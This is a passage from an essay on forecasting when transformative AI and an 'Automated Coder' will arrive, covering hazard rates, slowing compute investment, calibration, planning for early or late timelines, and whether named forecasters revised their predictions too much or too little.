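| 2029 | 18% | 12% | Late 2038 |
| 2030 | 12% | 7% | Late 2043 |
| 2031 | 8% | 4% | Late 2046 |
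| 2032 | 4% | 2% | Late 2048 |
| Each later year | 4% | Under 2% | One year later each year |

The most likely year for the milestone is 2027, and the chance that it arrives before 2030 is 45%, but there is a 21% chance that it arrives after 2049 or never. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, after a three-year wait, the median moves thirteen years, from late 2030 to late 2043. If the hazard rate had stayed at 18%, the median would have moved only three years. A forecaster who gave a median of 2030 in one interview and 2043 in another three years later would look foolish, but both answers could come from the same forecast.

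Reaching 2030 without the milestone would also be evidence that AI had helped with its own development less than people hoped. That would lower the hazard rate, in addition to the effect of any shortage of money or chips.

This argument doesn't really support a narrow forecast, since the 80% range in the table runs from mid-2027 to 2068. It conflicts with Ord's forecast about when the hazard rate peaks. Ord gave transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance within five years and a 50% chance by 2038. Those figures imply a hazard rate of a little over 4% a year until 2031 and between 6% and 7% for the next seven years, so the rate rises when the argument from slowing inputs implies it should fall. Ord could reply that AI will be closer to transformative by then, so each increase in computing power will be more likely to make it transformative. That is reasonable if today's AI is still far from transformative,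 but much less so if METR is right about Anthropic.

### When will computing power slow down?

The figures up to 2026 show little sign of a slowdown. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. But two sets of spending forecasts show growth slowing in 2028. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows the largest cloud companies' capital spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.5% in 2027, but only to 2.8% in 2028.

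Forecasts of this kind are not very stable. On 13 November 2026, the chip-industry analysts SemiAnalysis cut their forecast of spending on AI chips in 2029 by 41%, to $796 billion. They had published the previous version eleven days earlier, according to *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026), an investor newsletter. *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at the AI companies, tighter financing and delays to American data centres. Someone who had based a timeline on the earlier figures would have needed to revise it within two weeks.

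Growth in computing power should slow less than growth in spending, because each dollar buys more computing power over time. Most of SemiAnalysis' cut came from lower prices rather than fewer chips. If spending stays flat and each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power every year, new computing power grows by a factor of 1.4 a year instead of 2.5, which is about 2.7 times slower on a logarithmic scale. By Whitfill and colleagues' formula, a time horizon that doubles every 4 months would then double every 11. The same slowdown would cut an 18% hazard rate to about 7%, not the table's 4%, and reaching 2030 without the milestone would move the median to 2038 instead of 2043. Research staff will probably grow more slowly too, so the true hazard rate could be lower.

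The leading AI companies may be able to delay their own slowdown. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says that OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the world's supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. That works for a few years, after which their growth depends more on total production. The cloud companies are also running short of their own money. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that five of them were on course to spend more on construction and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in.

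Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates about half a year to buy chips, one to two years to build a data centre, and four to five years to build an advanced chip factory. Investors want to see returns from one step before paying for the next, so each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. By this estimate, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing power in about 2035, rather than 2030 as the trend implied. The delay could be smaller, since Elon Musk's xAI finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

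*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that repeating this decade's growth in computing power for pre-training would take until about 2050, unless AI is a transformative commercial success by about 2029. AI good enough to earn trillions of dollars could pay for its own growth, and the hazard rate might then never fall.

### Widening a forecast by hand

The AI Futures Model already includes slower growth in computing power and staff, but two of its three authors still thought in August that its output was too confident. As with the original *AI 2027* models, the spread of its results leaves out most of the chance that its equations are wrong. Lifland again moved his Automated Coder forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes, though by less than in April 2025, because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly. He was also worried that the model assumes data improves in step with methods,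 and guessed that modelling data properly would add a bit of time.

With Halstead's settings, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He reduced these to 60% and 80%. A ten-point cut sounds mild, but it roughly doubles the chance of waiting beyond 2035, from about 10% to 20%. Halstead made the cut by judgement, but one way to see its size is to mix the model with a much vaguer forecast that gives 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

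0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

So a forecaster would make this cut if they saw a 20% chance that the model was useless and would in that case use a forecast like Ord's.

Halstead's final percentiles have the same shape as the invented table, with a hazard rate that starts high and then drops.

| Period | Hazard rate implied by Halstead's August forecast, per year |
|---|---|
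| 2027–2028 | 25% |
| 2029 | 20% |
| 2030–2034 | 13% |
| 2035–2049 | 4–5% |

His median was January 2029. If 2030 begins without an Automated Coder and he learns nothing else, his median will become January 2035.

Both men allowed for unknown problems by moving the date later. This makes sense if the things a model leaves out are mostly obstacles, as they usually are in large projects. But the next big surprise, the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues inferred in November, pointed to an earlier date. A longer late tail does not protect against that kind of error. In August, Kokotajlo had made his forecast slightly narrower than the model's.

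Forecasters can also use judgement to narrow a distribution at both ends. Halstead capped the time between an Automated Coder and TED-AI at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulated runs, because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. He also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, to allow for bottlenecks the team might have missed.

### Calibrated first, then narrow

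A forecaster is calibrated if events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and if about 80% of outcomes fall inside the forecaster's 80% ranges. Calibration alone is easy. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. The usual standard is therefore to be as narrow as possible while staying calibrated. Statisticians call this narrowness sharpness. By this standard a wide forecast has no merit in itself, and Ord's case for one depends on the claim that nobody has the information to justify a narrower forecast.

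A weather forecaster learns every day whether a forecast was right. Suppose someone's 80% ranges contain the outcome only 60% of the time. After 20 independent forecasts, a typical record is 12 hits, which is 8 times as probable for this person as for a calibrated forecaster. After a single forecast, a miss is only twice as probable for this person, and a hit is slight evidence that they are calibrated.

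The first Automated Coder will arrive only once, so forecasts of its date are hard to test. A reader might start out split 50-50 between the invented table, which gives 2027 an 18% chance, and a flatter forecast that gives it 4%. The reader's confidence in the table should rise to 82% if the milestone arrives in 2027, but fall only to 46% if it doesn't. Both forecasts make the second outcome more likely, so 2027 will probably do little to show which forecast is better.

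Forecasters can test themselves on other questions in the meantime, such as next year's benchmark scores or revenue. The November surprise was one such test. If METR measured that speed-up correctly, the result favours anyone who had given it a 20% chance over Kokotajlo's model, which had given it less than 4%, by at least 5 to 1. But twenty forecasts about AI in the same year amount to far fewer than twenty separate tests, because one misjudgement about the pace of progress can make most of them wrong. They also provide very little evidence about the tail. Lifland's August forecast gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would come after October 2070, and nobody will be able to tell from 2027 scores whether 10% was right.

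### If it comes in 2027, and if it does not

We can tell that some plans are bad without knowing exactly how wide the distribution should be. In November Mowshowitz rejected any plan that assumes the crucial events will come after 2027, and any plan that depends on them happening in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

Ord thinks two mistakes are common in government. The first is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't, because that is also a credible outcome. The second is to wait until the uncertainty is resolved, by which time it will probably be too late for anything but crude, hurried measures.

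People who accept all this can still disagree about how to divide their effort. Greenblatt thinks most people should concentrate on short timelines. The world will have changed less, so they can plan in more detail, and he expects the danger to be greater. He also thinks that work aimed at an early date is more useful if the date turns out late than the other way round. Ord wants governments to hedge more against an early date, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone past hedging and begun to bet on it. For work that pays off in only one of the two cases, aiming early is better when:

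value if early ÷ value if late > chance of late ÷ chance of early

With an 18% chance of an early date, work aimed at the early case is the better choice only if it would be worth at least about 4.6 times as much in that case as work aimed at a later date would be worth in the late case. At 25% it has to be worth 3 times as much, and at 55% it is the better choice even if it is worth slightly less.

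Many projects would be useful in either case as long as they finish in time. Ord's example is a book that takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. If there is a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. In the invented table, the milestone has a 55% chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 45%. Writing it is still the right choice for someone whose best alternative is less than 45% as valuable. Ord thinks gaps of that size between a person's best and second-best options are fairly common. An early peak therefore makes a doctorate or a new organisation less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

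A plan for the later case also has to suit a different world. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, China may have built its own advanced chip industry in response to American export controls, and fewer people may listen to those who warned about 2027. Ord would put less effort into winning over whoever is in charge today, and less time into following which company is ahead. More time can also produce better ideas. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which wanted to reduce their nuclear bombers in a way the other side could verify. Somebody eventually suggested sawing the aircraft in half where spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with ideas like this only after working on a problem for a long time.

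For a charity that funds AI safety work, the choice is partly how fast to spend. If it spends everything in 2027, the invented table implies an 82% chance that the money will run out before the milestone arrives. If it spreads the money evenly over ten years, there is an 18% chance that it will have spent a tenth or less when the milestone arrives. Spending a third in 2027 would be a compromise, but if the milestone doesn't arrive that year, the hazard rate for 2028 is still 18% and the charity faces the same decision with less money.

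## Have forecasters revised their timelines too much or too little?

A charity that bases its spending on a published forecast also has to allow for the forecasters revising it next quarter. Their past revisions give some indication of how far to trust the latest forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland have the fullest record of revisions, because AI Futures Project reconstructed their past median forecasts for AGI from old posts, survey answers and Metaculus entries.

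| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – | Human–machine intelligence parity |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – | Human–machine intelligence parity |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – | Point of no return |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | Lifland's is for transformative AI |
| Early to mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 | |
| December 2022 | 2027 | – | |
| November 2023 | 2027 | – | Automation of 99% of fully remote jobs |
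| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 | |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Roughly TED-AI from here on |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |
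| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 | Assumes no deliberate slowdown |

Some of these entries are less certain than they look. Kokotajlo gave no median in 2018 or early 2020. He gave a 30% and then a 40% chance of parity by 2040, and AI Futures Project guessed the medians from those figures, so a change of ten percentage points appears in the table as twenty years. In April 2026 AI Futures Project said only that both medians had moved earlier by about a year and a half, though it agreed when a reader of its update took July 2029 from the chart as Kokotajlo's 50% date. The November range covers everyone who wrote the update by Lifland and colleagues, so at least one of them had a median before 2028 and at least one had a later median.

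### Revisions that nobody could have predicted

A rational forecaster's possible next revisions, weighted by probability, must average zero. This rule holds for the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by 2036, and for the mean date. It doesn't hold for the median, so nobody can use it to test the table above directly.

A forecaster's revisions can average zero even if most go the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance of AGI before 2030, and thinks each quarter has a 10% chance of bringing a breakthrough that would raise this to 58%. A quarter without a breakthrough must then lower it to 38%, since 0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 38% = 40%. The forecaster has a 90% chance of becoming slightly more sceptical each quarter, so a year of small downward revisions would not be a sign of bad judgement.

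Large moves are harder to excuse. Suppose a forecaster whose probability is now p has a chance r of ever reaching a higher probability q. If the forecaster's probabilities are sound, the event happens in a share q of the cases that get that far, so p must be at least r × q. Therefore:

r ≤ p ÷ q

Someone who starts at 10% should have at most a one-in-five chance of ever reaching 50%.

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares the sum of squared changes in a forecaster's probability, p, with the fall in p(1 − p). The sum includes small changes as well as large ones, so if a forecaster goes from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.6, then to 0.8, all three changes count.

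| Step | Squared movement | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Total | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The totals match, but that is partly luck, and they will stop matching when the question resolves. Either outcome brings the total fall in uncertainty to 0.25. If the event happens, the step from 0.8 to 1 brings total movement to 0.13. If it doesn't, the drop from 0.8 to 0 brings total movement to 0.73. Weighted by their probabilities of 80% and 20%, the two movement totals average 0.25, which equals the fall in uncertainty. So a careful forecaster would seem to revise too little four times out of five and far too much the fifth time. Because Augenblick and Rabin's equation is about averages, it takes many resolved questions to tell whether a forecaster is bad or just unlucky.

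Over enough questions, over-reaction and under-reaction look different. Forecasters who over-react later have to reverse their revisions. If a forecast goes from 0.5 to 0.8, back to 0.5 and then to 0.8 again, the squared changes add up to 0.27, while uncertainty falls by only 0.09. Forecasters who under-react move towards the answer gradually. Over four steps of 0.1 from 0.5 to 0.9, the squared changes total only 0.04, while uncertainty falls by 0.16.

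### Three forecasters' probabilities

Forecasters have published few probabilities for the same event at different times, but there are enough for a rough attempt.

In 2021, Lifland gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He raised that to about 20% in July 2022. By January 2026, his median for TED-AI was January 2035, which implies a slightly better than even chance of TED-AI by 2036.

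For Kokotajlo, the event is AGI by the end of 2027. His median of 2027 in January 2025 implies a probability of about 55%. A year later he gave 9% by the end of 2026 and about 28% by January 2029, which implies roughly 18% by the end of 2027. The midpoint of the authors' November range is 50%.

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the chance of full automation of AI research before 2029 at 25%. He lowered it to 15% after GPT-5. In a comment on the April 2026 update, he put his 25th percentile at about mid-2028 and his median at early 2031, which implies a chance of about 30% before 2029.

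| Forecaster | Path | Squared movement | Fall in uncertainty | Chance of such a path for a rational forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 10%, 20%, 52% | 0.11 | −0.16 | At most 19% |
| Kokotajlo | 55%, 18%, 50% | 0.24 | 0.00 | At most 20% |
| Greenblatt | 25%, 15%, 30% | 0.03 | −0.02 | At most 44% |

The last column uses the limit of p ÷ q, which applies twice for Kokotajlo. When his forecast fell from 55% to 18%, the chance he gave that AGI does *not* come by then rose from 45% to 82%. His forecast then rose from 18% to 50%, so the limit is (45 ÷ 82) × (18 ÷ 50), or 20%.

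All three moved more than expected under the test. Kokotajlo's movement of 0.24 is nearly all that he should have expected between January 2025 and the day the question resolves, yet he is no surer of the answer than when he started. But a one-in-five chance is only weak evidence of excessive revision, particularly when someone chose the event after seeing the record. Kokotajlo's and Greenblatt's cases also aren't independent evidence, since both paths end with a rise in 2026, when AI progress surprised almost everyone. Kokotajlo's last figure assumes that nobody slows development, but his first two may not.

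Lifland probably started with too low a probability and then corrected it too slowly. His forecasts show excess movement, but that doesn't mean he over-reacted, because his probability only went up, and uncertainty grows as a probability climbs from 10% towards 50%. His median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, even though each year without AGI should by itself have pushed it later. Someone who bet in 2021 that each revision would bring him closer to Kokotajlo would have won every time, as the gap between them shrank from 31 years to 3.

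Lifland started with a late forecast because he thought that people who work on AI and AI safety were selected for short timelines, or biased towards them. He was probably right, but that doesn't establish how much to discount their views, and he seems to have discounted them too heavily. He attributes his mid-2024 move to 2035 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines.

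One forecaster reports a more extreme case in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* Their median wait for superintelligence is under ten years after talking with Kokotajlo and decades after talking with certain other researchers. If they know whom they are meeting on Friday, they can predict Friday's revision, which a rational forecaster should never be able to do. The remedy is to hold a weighted average of the two views until one of those people offers a new argument.

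### When the model changes and the world does not

Kokotajlo shortened his timeline a long way and then lengthened it again, which looks like over-reaction, but much of the lengthening in 2025 came from arguments and corrections to models rather than from news about AI. When he moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, his main stated reason was the argument about benchmarks and gaps that Lifland and Jurkovic were developing, although he suspected that events such as a slowdown in pre-training had made him readier to accept it. Lifland's moves to 2033 and 2035 later that year also followed changes to the team's models, as well as evidence that AI could slow programmers down.

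Augenblick and Rabin's equation describes a perfect reasoner, who revises a forecast only in response to new evidence. Real forecasters also revise when they find mistakes in their formulas. If a correction moves the date one way and new evidence then moves it the other way, the forecast zigzags just as it would from over-reaction. Knowing the cause gives little reassurance to someone deciding whether to rely on the forecast, because the date swings just as far.

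Forecasts also move because forecasters use their own judgement to adjust their models' results. In January 2026, Lifland's final median for the Automated Coder was a year and a half later than his model's. His median for TED-AI was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because he thought the model made progress after the Automated Coder too slow. He gave reasons for both adjustments, but outsiders can't work out how either would change with new data.

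Greenblatt's comments on the April update include a small example of a forecast moving without new evidence. He first placed himself between Kokotajlo and Lifland, then thought about his numbers more carefully and decided that he was close to Lifland on both the Automated Coder and TED-AI. He added that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". Another reader pointed out that, on the latest time-horizon trend, AI would reach one-month tasks only about six months earlier than Greenblatt had assumed after GPT-5, yet his median for full automation had moved about two years. Greenblatt replied that he now also expected more help from AI and an earlier bend in the trend. Those reasons are legitimate, but they are much harder to check than the six-month change in the time-horizon projection.

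### Too one-sided, or months too late?

After METR's study of Anthropic, Tadepalli accused people of updating too quickly and called their updates "suspiciously asymmetric". Some had posted that the results made them feel physically ill, but this is weak evidence of a bad forecast, since someone could reasonably feel ill after raising their probability of humanity losing control from 10% to 20%. There is better evidence in how forecasters treated results that pointed the other way. Lifland and colleagues published a new forecast five days after METR's study, but none in response to Google DeepMind's report in October that its progress had not sped up.

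Ignoring such results could change a forecast a lot. Suppose METR's study moves a forecaster from 17% to 55% for a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. DeepMind's steady progress and OpenAI's survey, in which researchers implied only a modest speed-up, might each be twice as likely if the milestone won't arrive that year as if it will. If they are independent, accounting for both lowers the forecast to 23%.

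The difference may be innocent, though, because METR's result was very improbable even under Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, while DeepMind's steady line was close to what the forecasters already expected. Evidence that fits a forecast shouldn't move it much. The forecaster who goes to 58% after a breakthrough and 38% after an ordinary quarter will also look one-sided to anyone who notices only the big moves. Skipping the two-point reductions would be a mistake, because the forecast would then drift upwards by an average of 1.8 points a quarter, or about seven points a year, without the forecaster learning anything.

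AI Futures Project has updated its forecasts in both directions. Kokotajlo's median moved later four times in a row from February 2025 to January 2026, then moved earlier in the April update, which was subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Tadepalli's criticism applies better to some of the public reaction than to these forecasters' record.

Mowshowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint, that in many of the November updates people were "fixing their failure to update previously". OpenAI and Anthropic had already described how fast they were moving, and Mowshowitz asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic. He commented that the acceleration METR reported had obviously been happening.

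If a forecaster would go to 55% on seeing a result like METR's, and thinks that result 80% likely, their probability today should already be at least 44% (0.8 × 55%). A forecaster who went from 17% to 55% on seeing the result can't have thought it more than 31% likely. So anyone who moved that far in November and also said the study was no surprise was being inconsistent.

Lifland and colleagues can't be accused of that, because they said plainly that the result surprised them. A critic would have to argue that they should have expected it. Anthropic had publicly estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 by late September, six weeks before Lifland and colleagues published a revision. They had some excuse for waiting, since Anthropic has an interest in sounding impressive and METR does not. But in October Todd scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that AI company leaders had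 been only a little too optimistic. Someone who had read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well. On that record, people discounted the companies' statements too heavily, much as Lifland had discounted the AI safety community's in 2021.

Both complaints can be right if they apply to different people, or to the same people at different times. Mowshowitz also worries that some people are now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

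### What the resolved questions show

Short-range AI forecasts are a fairer test than AGI forecasts because they resolve, and they don't show a constant bias. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 2025, when forecasters overestimated progress, and advises them as a group not to update much on that result. Over Todd's longer period, which includes most of 2026, almost everyone underestimated it. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, experts did somewhat better, and Todd's own projections from March 2025 were also too slow.

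Cotra's forecasts for 2026 missed in the same direction. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra scores ten qualitative predictions made in January. The scoring came five months early because one prediction, that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal, appeared to have failed. On inspection, that failure was more ambiguous than it had seemed.

A forecaster who assumed after 2025 that everyone always overestimates AI would have done badly in 2026, and drawing the opposite lesson from 2026 would be just as risky.

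It is also unclear how a wrong benchmark prediction should affect someone's forecast of when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, so the same results should have moved them differently. But someone can also expect high scores and still have long timelines, because they think benchmarks measure little of what matters. They could predict every score correctly and learn almost nothing about AGI. Epoch AI cites this view as a crucial difference between Lifland and the start-up Mechanize.

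### Small steps

*Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied a four-year forecasting tournament with more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions. The most accurate forecasters revised their forecasts often and by small amounts. The less skilled tended either to confirm their first answer or to make rare, large revisions.

By this standard, a jump of two years or more in a single autumn looks bad. But Atanasov and colleagues also found that the forecasters who moved in small steps owed their advantage to better initial forecasts. People who start near the right answer don't need to move far, so their small steps are a result of skill, and someone who starts in the wrong place can't acquire that skill by taking small steps too. If Lifland had moved his median only one year at a time after 2021, he would have stayed wrong for longer.

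The tournament's questions also resolved, so Atanasov and colleagues could score everyone. With AGI, an observer can see how large a forecaster's revisions are but not whether they improve accuracy, and a stubborn forecaster who shortens their timeline by a month each quarter looks much like a skilled one. Small revisions may not be possible as the question nears resolution. A forecaster at 50% should still expect the squared changes in their probability to sum to 0.25 by the time the question resolves, and if the decisive evidence arrives in a few large pieces, the revisions have to be large too.

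The advice to update often carries over better, because it doesn't depend on where a forecaster starts. From April 2026, the AI Futures Project planned to update its forecasts every quarter. If Lifland and colleagues had also revised in September, when Anthropic published its estimate, some of November's jump would have come earlier, and critics would have had less reason to call them late.

Frequent updates are most useful if they include probabilities for fixed dates. In April, a reader asked to see how the forecasters' whole distributions had changed over time, not just their medians. If every update gave the chance of TED-AI by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2035, outsiders could apply Augenblick and Rabin's test without guessing, as they must now, that a median of "2027" means a 55% chance by the end of that year.
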